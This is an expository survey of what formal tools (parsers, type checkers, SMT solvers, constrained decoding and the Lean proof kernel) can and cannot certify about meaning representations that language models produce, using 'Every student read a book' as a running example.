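# What formal checkers can certify about meaning representations written by language models

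## Meaning representations, type checkers and proof systems

A meaning representation is a formal expression intended to capture what a sentence means, such as a logical formula, a graph with labelled links or a statement in the language of a proof assistant. English is ambiguous, and automated reasoning tools need input with one fixed interpretation. Before such a tool can decide whether a conclusion follows from some premises, both must be translated into meaning representations.

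For a long time people built the translators by hand. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) sketches the history. The early grammars and templates were precise, but they took a lot of work to build and were hard to extend to ordinary text. Neural parsers then learned the mapping from examples, and large language models now do much of it with few or no examples. Researchers call automatic translation into the language of a solver or proof assistant *autoformalization*. It is attractive because the language model does the translation and a program with known rules does the logic. But the program receives only the translation and has no access to what the original sentence meant.

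### One sentence in four notations

"Every student read a book" has two readings. Perhaps each student read some book or other, or perhaps there is one book that they all read. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use this sentence to illustrate ambiguity and treat both readings as legitimate. First-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", renders the first reading as

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)))

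Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ "there is", → "if … then" and ∧ "and". Whether the formula is true depends on a *structure*, which consists of a non-empty domain of things and a specification of which things are students, which are books, and who read what. The predicate names have no meaning in the logic. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by replacing the predicate Cube with P₁ throughout a formula. The result is logically identical, so nothing in the original formula fixed its subject as cubes.

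A typed lambda term builds the same meaning out of functions:

every(student, λu. a(book, λv. read(u, v)))

This follows the pattern that *Quantifiers, Anaphora, and Intensionality* uses for "Every candidate appointed a manager". The expression λv. read(u, v) is the function that takes an individual v and returns "true" if u read v. Every part has a type. Individuals have type e, truth values have type t, and "student" has type e → t because it turns an individual into a truth value. The words "every" and "a" each take two such properties and return a truth value. "Every student" does not have type e, even though it can stand wherever a name can. As Boyer (2025) explains in *A Diagrammatic Calculus for a Functional Model of Natural Language Semantics*, "Jupiter" refers to an entity, but no single entity is the referent of "every planet".

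The third notation, Abstract Meaning Representation or AMR, is a graph of concepts with labelled relations between them. People usually write it as indented text:

```
(r / read-01
   :ARG0 (s / student
            :mod (a / all))
   :ARG1 (b / book))
```

The label read-01 identifies one sense of the verb "read" in PropBank, a collection of verb senses and their roles. The ARG0 link leads to the reader and the ARG1 link to the thing read. AMR leaves out many distinctions between sentences. According to *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (Mansouri, 2025), "John eats" and "John is eating" have the same graph, as do an active sentence and its passive counterpart.

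AMR also leaves out scope, the order in which quantifiers such as "every" and "a" apply. Pustejovsky, Xue and Lai (2019), in *Modeling Quantification and Scope in Abstract Meaning Representations*, compare "Everyone in the room listened to a talk", where there is one talk, with "Everyone drank a coffee at noon", where each person has their own. AMR does not distinguish the two, and the graph above fits both readings of the student sentence. They add a node that orders the quantifiers, while Bos (2019), in *Separating Argument Structure from Logical Structure in AMR*, adds indices for contexts. AMR's expressive power is limited. Bos, in *Expressive Power of Abstract Meaning Representations*, gives a systematic translation from AMR into first-order logic, but it allows at most one universal quantifier per sentence.

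Discourse representation structures, the fourth notation, come from a theory of how sentences connect in a text. Each structure is a box with two parts, the *discourse referents* (the things under discussion) on top and conditions on them below. For the student sentence, an outer box with no referents of its own contains a single condition, a conditional between two smaller boxes:

```
+------------+        +------------+
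| x          |        | y          |
+------------+   =>   +------------+
| student(x) |        | book(y)    |
|            |        | read(x, y) |
+------------+        +------------+
```

The conditional holds if, for every x that fits the left box, there is a y that fits the right one. Moving y and book(y) to the outer box gives the reading with one shared book. The position of y also affects whether a pronoun in the next sentence can refer to the book. A pronoun can refer back only to a referent that is accessible from the pronoun's position, and a referent inside a conditional is not accessible from outside it. The continuation "It was very long" therefore goes naturally with the shared book. In *Exploring Neural Methods for Parsing Discourse Representation Structures*, van Noord, Abzianidze and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to write fuller structures than this simplified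 one. Theirs also include tense, referents for events and dictionary senses for the words.

### How a language model writes one

A language model writes a formula the same way it writes English, one token at a time. The simplest way to get a formula from a model is *prompting*, which leaves the model unchanged. The prompt contains an instruction, often some sentences paired with correct formulas, and sometimes a request to reason before answering.

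Some prompts split the task in two, because a model has to choose a vocabulary before it can write a formula. Brunello and colleagues call the first step ontology extraction and the second logical translation. The choice of vocabulary limits what the formula can express. In one of their examples, "Every student passed some exam" can become ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x)), which is a fair rendering but has no way to specify which exam a student passed. A two-place predicate Passed(x, y) makes that possible. Brunello and colleagues judge that frontier reasoning models already get strong results on logical translation from simple prompts when the prompt supplies the vocabulary.

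*Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights by further training on sentences paired with formulas. Experts wrote the formulas in FOLIO, a dataset of about 3,800 pairs. GPT-4 generated the roughly 28,000 pairs in MALLS. Large machine-written datasets typically guarantee that formulas are well formed, but Brunello and colleagues note that the datasets' makers do not explicitly check that each formula matches its sentence in meaning. A model trained on such a dataset can learn the mistakes of the model that wrote it. Some researchers add reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its formula is close to a reference formula.

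Systems often use checkers already at this stage. Most commonly, a syntax checker or theorem prover processes the output, its error message goes back into the prompt, and the model tries again until a formula passes or the attempts run out. Another method restricts the model at each step to tokens that keep the string grammatical. Both methods ensure that any formula they produce is well formed. Checking the meaning is harder because it requires comparing the formula with an English sentence, and a theorem prover can process only the formula.

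### What each checker takes in and returns

A *parser* takes a string and a grammar and returns either a tree that shows how the string's parts fit together or an error. Parsers for logical notation usually include further tests of form. The parser in Clark and Katz's system rejects a formula that has a syntax error, a variable that no quantifier introduces, or a predicate used with different numbers of arguments. Van Noord and colleagues wrote a checker for discourse representation structures that verifies, among other things, that there is a single main box and that some accessible box introduces each referent. Models sometimes fail even these basic tests. In cross-validation, the character-by-character version of the 2018 network produced ill-formed structures 6.2% of the time. Clark and Katz collected 3,000 translations of deliberately long sentences from three small open models, chosen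 for accessibility rather than strength, and 1,288 of the translations were malformed.

A *type checker* takes a parsed expression and a declaration of the type of each basic symbol. It returns the type of the whole expression, or an error where a function is applied to an argument of the wrong type. It mostly applies the rule that if f has type A → B and p has type A, then f applied to p has type B. In the lambda term above, read(u, v) has type t because u and v have type e. So λv. read(u, v) has type e → t, which is what "a" requires as its second argument, and the checker continues outward until it finds that the whole term has type t, the type of expressions that are true or false. The checker uses no facts about students or books. The declarations come from whoever set up the vocabulary, which is sometimes the language model.

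An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a formula and searches for a structure that makes it true. "Satisfiable" means that such a structure exists, and the solver can usually supply one. "Unsatisfiable" means that none exists. The third possible result, "unknown", is unavoidable in general because no procedure decides satisfiability for every first-order formula. Clark and Katz give the solver Z3 three seconds per comparison by default before they count the result as inconclusive.

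Entailment and equivalence also reduce to satisfiability. Premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises together with the negated conclusion are unsatisfiable. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent exactly when ¬(φ ↔ ψ) is unsatisfiable. If φ and ψ are the two readings of the student sentence, a solver can find a structure with two students and two books in which each student read a different book. The first reading is true in that structure and the second is false, so the readings are not equivalent.

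A *proof assistant* takes a theorem stated in a formal language and a proof of it, checks every step against a small set of logical rules, and accepts or rejects the proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) describes the stages in Lean, the proof assistant that matters most for the work on language models. People usually write *tactics*, commands that build the proof piece by piece, instead of writing out the full proof. Lean turns the tactics into a single object, the *proof term*. A small trusted program called the *kernel* then checks the proof term, not the tactics. Lean's parser and type checker can also check a statement without a proof. A statement that passes is said to *compile*, even if nobody has proved it.

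Lean's kernel can check proofs by checking types because of the *Curry–Howard correspondence*, on which a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type. Implication is the easiest case. To prove "if A then B" one assumes A and derives B. To write a function of type A → B one takes an input of type A and constructs an output of type B. These are the same activity, and using an implication corresponds to applying the function to an argument. The other logical words have their counterparts:

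| Proposition | What a proof of it is, as a program |
|---|---|
| A → B | a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| A ∧ B | a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B |
| ∀x P(x) | a function that takes any x and returns a proof of P(x) |
| ∃x P(x) | some particular x, paired with a proof of P(x) |

The last two rows need *dependent types*, types that may mention values, since P(x) is a different proposition for each x. The student sentence supplies a small example. If one book was read by every student, then every student read a book, and in Lean the statement and its whole proof look like this:

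```
theorem shared_book (Thing : Type)
    (Student Book : Thing → Prop) (Read : Thing → Thing → Prop) :
    (∃ y, Book y ∧ ∀ x, Student x → Read x y) →
    (∀ x, Student x → ∃ y, Book y ∧ Read x y) :=
  fun ⟨y, hy, h⟩ x hx => ⟨y, hy, h x hx⟩
```

The last line is a function whose first input consists of the shared book y, a proof hy that y is a book, and a function h that yields, for any student, a proof that the student read y. Given a thing x and a proof hx that x is a student, it returns y, the proof that y is a book, and h x hx, the proof that x read y. The function's type is the theorem, so type-checking the function checks the proof. No such function exists for the converse, because the structure with two students and two books is a counterexample.

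### The running example

Suppose that several language models receive "Every student read a book" and return these five candidates:

| | Candidate output | In words |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y))) | for every student there is a book that the student read |
| (b) | ∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y))) | there is one book that every student read |
| (c) | ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(y, x))) | for every student there is a book that read the student |
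| (d) | ∀x (Student(x) ∧ ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y))) | everything is a student and read a book |
| (e) | ∀x (Student(Read) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y))) | no coherent meaning: "student" applies to the predicate "read" |

Candidates (a) and (b) are the two legitimate readings. The mistakes in (c) and (d) are familiar. Clark and Katz list misused connectives among the errors that earlier studies found in language models' translations. To test a validator, they also edit correct formulas, and reversing arguments is one of those edits.

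Candidate (d) differs from (a) only in having ∧ in place of →. Candidate (a) requires nothing of things that are not students, whereas (d) requires everything in the domain, including chairs and books, to be a student who has read something. Candidate (d) can still be true, for instance in a domain whose only member is both a student and a book and has read itself. If the vocabulary has a single type for all individuals, a type checker rejects (e) and accepts the other four.

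Existing programs address the first four of the following questions about such an output, though they do not always reach an answer. The fifth cannot be answered from the output alone because it also concerns the sentence. The last arises when the sentence is a step in a model's *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes on the way to an answer.

1. Is the output well-formed, that is, does it follow the grammar of its notation and properly introduce every variable?
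2. Is it well-typed, with every function and predicate applied to arguments of the kind it accepts?
3. Is it satisfiable, or does it contradict itself?
4. Is it provable from the premises or axioms at hand?
5. Is it correct in meaning: does it mean what the sentence means in its context?
6. Does the trace reflect the computation that produced the model's answer?

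## What a type checker establishes

A type checker can determine whether an expression is well-formed and well-typed from the expression and a list of declarations, without using the sentence that the expression is supposed to translate. More informative declarations let it catch more mistakes in meaning, but they also exclude some true sentences.

### Checking the form of a discourse structure

The checker that van Noord and colleagues wrote for discourse representation structures goes by the name REFEREE. Abzianidze, van Noord and colleagues (2019), in *The First Shared Task on Discourse Representation Structure Parsing*, used it to screen the entries to a competition. REFEREE works on a flat version of the box notation, a list of clauses that each start with the label of a box. This is the list for "Tom isn't afraid of anything":

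```
b1 REF x1               b0 NOT b3
b1 male "n.02" x1       b3 REF s1
b1 Name x1 "tom"        b3 afraid "a.01" s1
b2 REF t1               b3 Experiencer s1 x1
b2 time "n.08" t1       b3 Stimulus s1 x2
b2 EQU t1 "now"         b3 Time s1 t1
                        b3 REF x2
                        b3 entity "n.01" x2
```

The main box, b0, contains only a negation. Inside the negation, b3 describes a state s1 in which x1 is afraid of x2. Boxes b1 and b2 hold what the sentence presupposes: a male called Tom and a present time. Codes such as "n.02" identify word senses in the dictionary WordNet.

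REFEREE first infers each variable's type from the operators it appears with. For example, NOT takes a box, so b3 is a box, and REF introduces an entity, so x1 is an entity. REFEREE ignores the letters b, x, s and t in variable names because they only help human readers, and a neural network may use them inconsistently.

REFEREE then looks for the binder of each entity, the REF clause that introduces it. The variable x1 occurs in b3, but its REF clause is in b1, so b1 must be accessible from b3, and REFEREE records that relation between the boxes. Some texts also have discourse relations, such as the CONTINUATION that links the two halves of "He played the piano and she sang". For these, REFEREE checks that both linked boxes exist in the same larger structure.

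Finally, the checker follows the recorded relations from box to box. It rejects the structure if the relations form a loop or if there is not exactly one main box. A structure that passes translates into a first-order formula with no unbound variables, which is either true or false for any given set of individuals and relations.

Small edits to the Tom example show what this check covers. Removing the clause "b3 REF x2" leaves nothing to introduce x2, so REFEREE rejects the list. If we remove "b0 NOT b3" instead, every variable still has a binder and b3 becomes the main box, so the remaining thirteen clauses are well-formed, but they mean that Tom is afraid of something. Swapping x1 and x2 in the original Experiencer and Stimulus clauses also gives a well-formed list, but it means that nothing is afraid of Tom.

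The competition included a baseline parser that Abzianidze and colleagues call SPAR. It returns the same structure for every input, the one for "Tom voted for himself", so its output is always well-formed but almost never right.

### Typing the five candidates

The simplest system builds all its types from e, for individuals, and t, for truth values. The checker needs the rule that a function of type A → B takes an argument of type A and returns something of type B. It also needs a rule of abstraction for λ: if M has type B on the assumption that x has type A, then λx. M has type A → B. Finally, it needs a type for each symbol. The system treats connectives and quantifiers as functions, and ∃y φ is short for ∃ applied to λy. φ.

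| Symbol | Type |
|---|---|
| Student, Book | e → t |
| Read | e → (e → t) |
| ∧ and → (the connectives) | t → (t → t) |
| ∀, ∃ | (e → t) → t |

With these declarations, the checker types candidate (a), the reading on which each student read some book or other, from the inside out:

```
 1. x : e   and   y : e                        assumptions
 2. Book(y) : t                                Book applied to y
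 3. Read(x, y) : t                             Read applied to x, then to y
 4. Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y) : t                   ∧ applied to 2 and 3
 5. λy. (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)) : e → t         abstraction over y
 6. ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)) : t              ∃ applied to 5
 7. Student(x) : t                             Student applied to x
 8. Student(x) → ∃y (...) : t                  → applied to 7 and 6
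 9. λx. (Student(x) → ∃y (...)) : e → t        abstraction over x
10. ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (...)) : t             ∀ applied to 9
```

Candidate (b), with one shared book, uses the same rules in a different order. In (c), where the book reads the student, line 3 becomes Read(y, x) : t, which is well typed because x and y both have type e. In (d), where everything is a student, line 8 has ∧ in place of →, and both connectives have the same type. Only (e) fails the type check. It contains Student(Read), but Student requires an argument of type e and Read has type e → (e → t).

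The results for (c) and (d) follow from a general property of such systems. Replacing part of a well-typed expression with another part of the same type leaves the whole expression well-typed. In this vocabulary, ∀ can replace ∃, and Book can replace Student. A negation can go in front of any formula because it takes an expression of type t and returns another of type t. A formula meaning "No student read a book" therefore passes the type check when offered as a translation of "Every student read a book".

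The checker does establish that the expression has a truth value. Given any domain of individuals, and any choice of functions of the declared types for the symbols, an expression of type t with no free variables is either true or false. Candidate (e) is neither, so a solver can use only the other four, whichever sentence they came from.

### What richer types catch

A single type e for all individuals gives the checker very little to go on. Someone who sets up the vocabulary in Lean can instead declare students and books as separate types and let "read" relate the one to the other. Lean's type of propositions, Prop, takes the place of t:

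```
variable (Student Book : Type) (Read : Student → Book → Prop)

#check ∀ x : Student, ∃ y : Book, Read x y    -- (a) accepted
#check ∃ y : Book, ∀ x : Student, Read x y    -- (b) accepted
#check ∀ x : Student, ∃ y : Book, Read y x    -- (c) rejected
```

Lean now rejects (c), because y is a book and the first argument of Read must be a student. The mistake in (d) can no longer be written. The original notation needed a connective, as in "if x is a student, then …", and (d) had the wrong one. Here the quantifier ranges over students, so there is no connective between the noun and the rest of the sentence.

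Candidate (b) still passes, as it should under any type system, because it is a legitimate reading of the sentence. Which reading a speaker intended depends on the context.

Treating nouns as types is part of a wider programme in the study of meaning. Kovalev and Angiuli (2025), in *A dependently-typed calculus of event telicity and culminativity*, note that simple type theory has dominated the formal semantics of natural language since Richard Montague's work around 1970. Interest in dependent types is more recent, and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis and Zhaohui Luo are prominent in that work. In their approach, common nouns are types, a verb's type specifies what the verb can apply to, and a proof assistant can check inferences between the resulting formulas.

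Dependent types can encode finer distinctions than the one between students and books. "John ate the soup" describes an event with a built-in endpoint, when the soup is gone, while "John ate soup" describes an event without one. Linguists call the first kind of event telic, and only a telic event can *culminate*, or reach its endpoint. In Kovalev and Angiuli's calculus, whether an event is telic depends on the noun phrase for the thing affected, and culmination is defined only for telic events. A formula in which John's eating soup culminates is therefore a type error, whereas a checker with a single type for all events would accept it. Kovalev and Angiuli formalised the rules and their examples in the proof assistant Agda.

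All such systems have two limits. First, type checking can detect reversed arguments only if the two arguments differ in type. For "Every student helped a student", the reversed formula is as well-typed as the correct one. Second, a checker can verify that a formula fits its declarations, but it can miss a mistake made consistently in both. If a language model declares Read as a relation from books to students, Lean accepts (c) and rejects (a).

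### What richer types wrongly reject

If a vocabulary declares that eating relates animals to food, the checker rejects "The book ate the goat", which is probably a mistranslation. It also rejects "The toddler ate a coin", which may well be true and is the kind of sentence found in medical records. It rejects ordinary metaphors too, such as "Inflation ate her savings", because inflation is not an animal and savings are not food.

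Another common pattern is *coercion*, in which a listener reinterprets a word for one kind of thing as referring to another kind. The verb "begin" should take an activity as its argument, but in "The student began the book" the argument is a physical object. Listeners understand that the student began reading the book, or perhaps writing it. A strict checker rejects the direct translation of the sentence.

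Changes to the vocabulary can make the checker accept good formulas that it would otherwise reject. The vocabulary can include a function from books to the activity of reading them, which the checker inserts where "begin" is applied to a book. It can also make students a subtype of persons, so that whatever applies to persons applies to students. But each such change also admits mistaken formulas. A declaration loose enough to let toddlers eat coins also allows coins in every other formula about food. Removing every restriction returns the system to the single type e.

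Even linguists' careful rules have exceptions. Kovalev and Angiuli treat English noun phrases with a determiner, such as "three apples" or "the soup", as the ones that give an event an endpoint. They test for an endpoint by adding "in ten minutes", since one can say "John ate three apples in ten minutes" but not "John ate apples in ten minutes". They note that "some apples" has a determiner but behaves like "apples" on this test. Languages also differ. In Mandarin, one can say that Mary ate an apple and then add that two bites were left. Their calculus allows for this because it distinguishes having an endpoint from reaching it, which many earlier accounts did not.

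Lean rejected (c) because the declaration of Read encodes a fact about the world, that students read books and books do not read students. Lean did not compare (c) with the English sentence. If a children's story contained the line "Every student was read by a book", (c) would be the right translation and Lean would still reject it. A rich type system filters out implausible statements, which helps with translation to the extent that people say plausible things and mistranslations are implausible.

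### Making ill-formed output impossible

A checker can also run while the model is writing, a method called *constrained decoding*. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) explains it in terms of a monitor that keeps track of the text so far. At each step, the language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The monitor tests whether the text plus a given token could still become a complete, valid output. If it can't, that token gets probability zero, and the model chooses among the rest.

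For a grammar, the test has a neat mathematical form. Let L be the set of strings that can still complete the output. The *derivative* of L with respect to a character c is the set of strings that can follow c:

∂c(L) = { w : cw ∈ L }

The monitor allows c exactly when this set is not empty, and then replaces L with the derivative for the next step. If a token has several characters, the monitor repeats this for each character.

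Suppose the model has written "∀x (Student(x)". A comma cannot come next, because no formula continues that way. Both → and ∧ are possible, since each can lead to a complete formula. Writing → leads towards (a), and writing ∧ leads towards (d). The monitor provides no basis for choosing between them, so the choice depends on the model's own probabilities.

A monitor that also keeps a table of declared types can check types as well as grammar, so it can rule out (e) as the model writes it. After "Student(" the argument must be an individual, which has type e, and no continuation of "Read" has that type. Maghera and colleagues illustrate this kind of type tracking with a small language of sums, in which each expression passes its type up to the expression that contains it. In (5 + 2.3) + "oops", the inner sum is a decimal number and the outer sum adds a string to it, so the program is invalid.

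Their own system lets whoever sets it up specify further properties of a program, which a solver then checks. In one example, an unfinished C program requests memory, then stores 16 divided by a number there. The request may fail and the number may be zero, so the system has to block the line unless earlier code rules out both. They prove the method sound and complete, assuming the solver always answers. Real solvers sometimes return "unknown", in which case the system either rejects the token or continues and checks later.

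The literature calls this "semantic" constrained decoding, which can be misleading here because the term refers to properties of the program, such as never dividing by zero. The solver has no information about whether the user wanted to divide 16 by the program's divisor.

When a monitor constrains decoding, the reported share of well-formed output is 100% regardless of translation quality, provided the model finishes its output. Constrained decoding can also make errors harder to notice. Where the model would have produced an ill-formed string, which at least shows that something has gone wrong, it now produces a well-formed one that may well be wrong.

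### Validity and accuracy in practice

Comparing the form of an output with its accuracy requires a measure of accuracy, and for AMR the usual one is *Smatch*. It breaks each graph into triples, matches the variables of the two graphs to make as many triples agree as it can, and counts those that do. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In Mansouri's example, the reference graph is for "The dog chased the ball" and the parser returns a graph for "The canine chased the toy". Three of five triples agree (the chasing and the two roles), so the score is 0.6.

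By the same count, a graph for "The ball chased the dog" also scores 0.6, because the three concepts match but the two roles do not. The measure gives a near-paraphrase and a reversal the same score, so it is more informative about large differences between parsers than about any single graph. A similar program for discourse structures, Counter, compares clauses and gives an ill-formed structure a score of zero.

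Among discourse parsers, well-formed output is a poor guide to accuracy. *MACT* (Liu, 2024) compared four systems on English sentences, using a graph version of the notation. UD-Boxer, which converts grammatical analyses into discourse graphs by rule, never produced an ill-formed graph but had the lowest F1 of the four, at 81.8. A neural system with 2.3% ill-formed output scored 92.5, and Liu's own model scored 96.3 with 0.2%.

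Training can also raise a model's F1 while making ill-formed output more common. When Liu took a model trained on four languages and trained it further on English alone, its English F1 on the development data rose from 93.8 to 95.8, but its share of ill-formed graphs also rose, from 0.17% to 0.43%. Among the earlier networks of van Noord and colleagues, the character-by-character version likewise had a higher F1 than the word-by-word version (73.7 against 69.4) but produced slightly more ill-formed structures (6.2% against 5.8%).

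The rate of ill-formed output also depends on the notation. The model that produced 0.43% ill-formed graphs has a counterpart trained in the same way on the clause notation, and 3.17% of its output was ill-formed. Clauses have variables, and a model can fail to introduce one. The graphs have no variables, so that mistake cannot occur, although a link can still point past the end of the graph. Unlike the clauses, the graphs also don't record the box in which each presupposition belongs, so part of the improvement in form comes from representing less information.

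Checking form cannot detect many of the errors these parsers make. On English clauses, Liu's model scored 95 for logical operators such as negation but only 77 for verb senses, and replacing one verb sense with another leaves the structure well-formed. Given only the word "Hello", the parsers tended to add a predicate for a female person, which Liu suggests may be a gender bias from the training data.

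The first tests of general-purpose language models on AMR already showed that a graph can be valid in form but wrong in meaning. In *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator*, Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 for AMR graphs. According to Mansouri, all of GPT-4's graphs were valid even without examples in the prompt, but the models struggled to produce the correct ones. With five examples, every model reached 100% validity and got more of the details right. The models showed a similar pattern of errors when asked about the same sentences in plain English, for instance which event was the main one. Their trouble therefore cannot have been only with the notation, which is the part a validator checks.

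Those models are no longer current, and fine-tuning has since narrowed the gap with specialised parsers. In *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, Ho (2025) fine-tuned four small open models on about 55,000 sentences with hand-made graphs. The best specialised system in the comparison scored 0.854. Ho also tested the four models on a larger set of graphs that other parsers had produced, with 500 graphs at each depth. A graph's depth is the length of the longest path from its top node to a node with nothing below it.

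| Model | F1, hand-made graphs | F1, machine-made graphs | Invalid graphs per 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 | 0.804 | 0.81 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.793 | 0.78 | 32.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.783 | 0.78 | 7.3 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.779 | 0.75 | 6.3 |

LLaMA-3.2 scores best on meaning and Phi-3.5 on form. Ho sees a trade-off between the two and suggests that Phi's instruction tuning favours structure. Four models are weak evidence for this. Gemma-2 is worst on form but not best on meaning, and the DeepSeek model is nearly as good as Phi on form and slightly better on meaning. On the hand-made graphs, the margins of error for the first- and last-place models overlap.

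The deepest graphs are stronger evidence that validity and accuracy are separate properties. At depth 12, 93% of Phi's graphs were valid, compared with 76% of LLaMA's and 64% of Gemma's. Yet accuracy, measured by F1, was nearly the same for all four models, between 0.72 and 0.75 at depths 11 and 12.

General models without such training did far worse in a later test. In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) had two open models of moderate size write AMR graphs directly. Qwen3-32B scored 0.12 and Ministral-14B scored 0.09, while the specialised parser SPRING scored 0.84. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that general models struggle to write valid AMR, but they give no validity rate for either model, so the low scores could come from broken graphs, wrong graphs or both. The scores are also weak evidence about the strongest current models.

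A validator gives hardly any help in choosing among the candidate graphs a specialised parser produces, because nearly all of them are now valid. Kumar and colleagues had six such parsers produce up to ten candidates per sentence, and fewer than 1% were invalid. Disagreement between the candidates was a somewhat better guide than validity to which sentences a parser had got wrong, but still a weak one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best parser averaged 0.27.

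Two Anthropic models also had trouble with a related notation, minimal recursion semantics, which records who did what to whom and can leave the order of quantifiers open. In *Scoring Both Directions* (2026), which gave them three examples in the prompt, they could turn such structures into sentences but could not reliably parse sentences into the structures.

More examples and extended thinking did not close the gap in parsing. The paper leaves open whether retrieval or constrained decoding would narrow it. A monitor that enforces only form would remove only ill-formed structures. The constraints would have to use information from the sentence to make well-formed but wrong structures less likely, for example by allowing only predicates that the sentence's words can express.

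## What a proof adds, and what it leaves open

A well-typed formula can still contradict itself, be false, or fail to follow from the premises. Solvers and proof assistants can often determine whether it has any of these problems. Their answers apply to the formula as written and the axioms and definitions it relies on. To conclude anything about whether the formula translates the original sentence correctly, we also need to know something about the sentence, for instance that it is true.

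Checking satisfiability adds little. All four well-typed candidate translations of "Every student read a book" are satisfiable, including mistaken ones in which the books read the students (c) or everything is a student who has read a book (d).

A proof establishes that a formula follows from others. Suppose the premises are "Every student read a book", "Ana is a student" and "Ben is a student", and the conclusion is that Ana and Ben read the same book. If a language model translates the first premise as (b), with one shared book, Lean will accept a proof of the conclusion. If the model writes (a), which allows each student to have read a different book, the conclusion doesn't follow. The proof from (b) is correct at every step, but it doesn't establish whether the speaker meant (b).

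### What a Lean proof depends on

Proof assistants are large programs with a lot of automation for finding proofs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users do not have to trust that automation, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof wherever it came from. The same holds when a language model writes the proof. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which uses search programs to settle questions in algebra, states that a faulty search program may miss a result or produce a file that Lean rejects, but cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. Users still have to trust the kernel, the permitted axioms and the definition of the goal.

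| What the result depends on | What can go wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel | A bug lets it accept a proof of a false statement | Run an independently written checker |
| The axioms | An added axiom is false or contradicts another | List the axioms that the proof uses |
| The absence of "sorry" | Part of the proof is missing | Look for sorry's axiom in the same list |
| The definitions | A symbol does not mean what its name suggests | Read the definitions |

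A *soundness bug* is a kernel bug that makes a false statement provable. Someone who exploits one can get the kernel to certify a proof of False, the proposition that should have no proof (*The Equational Theories Project*, 2025). *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that Lean 4.32.1 fixed a soundness bug that people found with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, which OpenAI reported after adversarial testing by AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of these to produce two different proofs of False.

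A second checker reduces this risk. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one written in Lean itself. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the original and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. But a second checker examines the same formal statement as the first, so their agreement is no evidence that the translation is correct.

A solver requires more trust than a small kernel. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026) points out that Z3 and CVC5, a similar solver, each have hundreds of thousands of lines of formally unverified code. When a solver returns a finite structure, a much simpler program can confirm that the formula is true in it. An answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no such structure, so the user has to trust the solver unless it also outputs a proof that another program can check.

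An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, which make equivalent propositions equal, let a proof pick an element from any non-empty type, and make related elements equal in a quotient type. Lean's reference manual describes these three as known to be consistent, but warns that a false or conflicting axiom undermines every proof that uses it. Lean therefore records which axioms each proof depends on.

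The same record shows whether a proof is complete. The keyword *sorry* lets a file compile with a gap in it. It uses an axiom called sorryAx, which can prove anything, according to Lean's documentation. A translator who only wants to state a theorem can legitimately end it with "by sorry". *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) studies how well language models translate textbook statements into Lean. It counts a Lean proof only if the proof's record lists no axioms beyond the three standard ones, which rules out sorryAx. Some proofs also depend on Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel, and Lean marks these with further axioms.

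Definitions are the hardest part of the table to check, because no program can compare them with what people meant. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote proofs about xv6, a small operating system, in the proof assistant Rocq. Nobody had to inspect the proofs, but the result still depends on whether the main theorem is meaningful and on a formal description of the processor, in which the project found a bug. The Lean manual similarly states that Lean's proof checks are useful only if the formal statement has its intended meaning.

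### Proved, refuted or undecided

A prover can test a statement by trying to prove both it and its negation. *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of how faithfully language models formalise mathematical reasoning, first compiles each statement with the placeholder proof "by sorry" to check its form. It then gives the statement and its negation to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs. The statement counts as proved if Lean accepts a proof of it, refuted if Lean accepts a proof of the negation, and inconclusive if Lean accepts neither.

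The negation has to cover the whole statement. Most theorems have the form "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)", where H collects the hypotheses and C is the conclusion. The negation is "there is an x with H(x) and not C(x)", so one counterexample proves it. Negating only the conclusion would give "for every x, if H(x) then not C(x)", which is usually a much stronger claim. A prover that tried only this version would miss most false statements, because they typically hold in some cases and fail in others.

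A faithful translation is true exactly when the sentence is. What an outcome tells us about the translation therefore depends on whether the sentence is true:

| Outcome | If the sentence is true | If the sentence is false |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The translation may be faithful, or it may state a different truth | The translation is wrong |
| Refuted | The translation is wrong | The translation may be faithful, or it may state a different falsehood |
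| Undecided | Weak evidence at most | Weak evidence at most |

When a sentence is true, proving its translation fails to rule out many translation mistakes. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a translator who turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into a statement about prime numbers. Both statements are theorems, so the mistranslation also has a correct proof.

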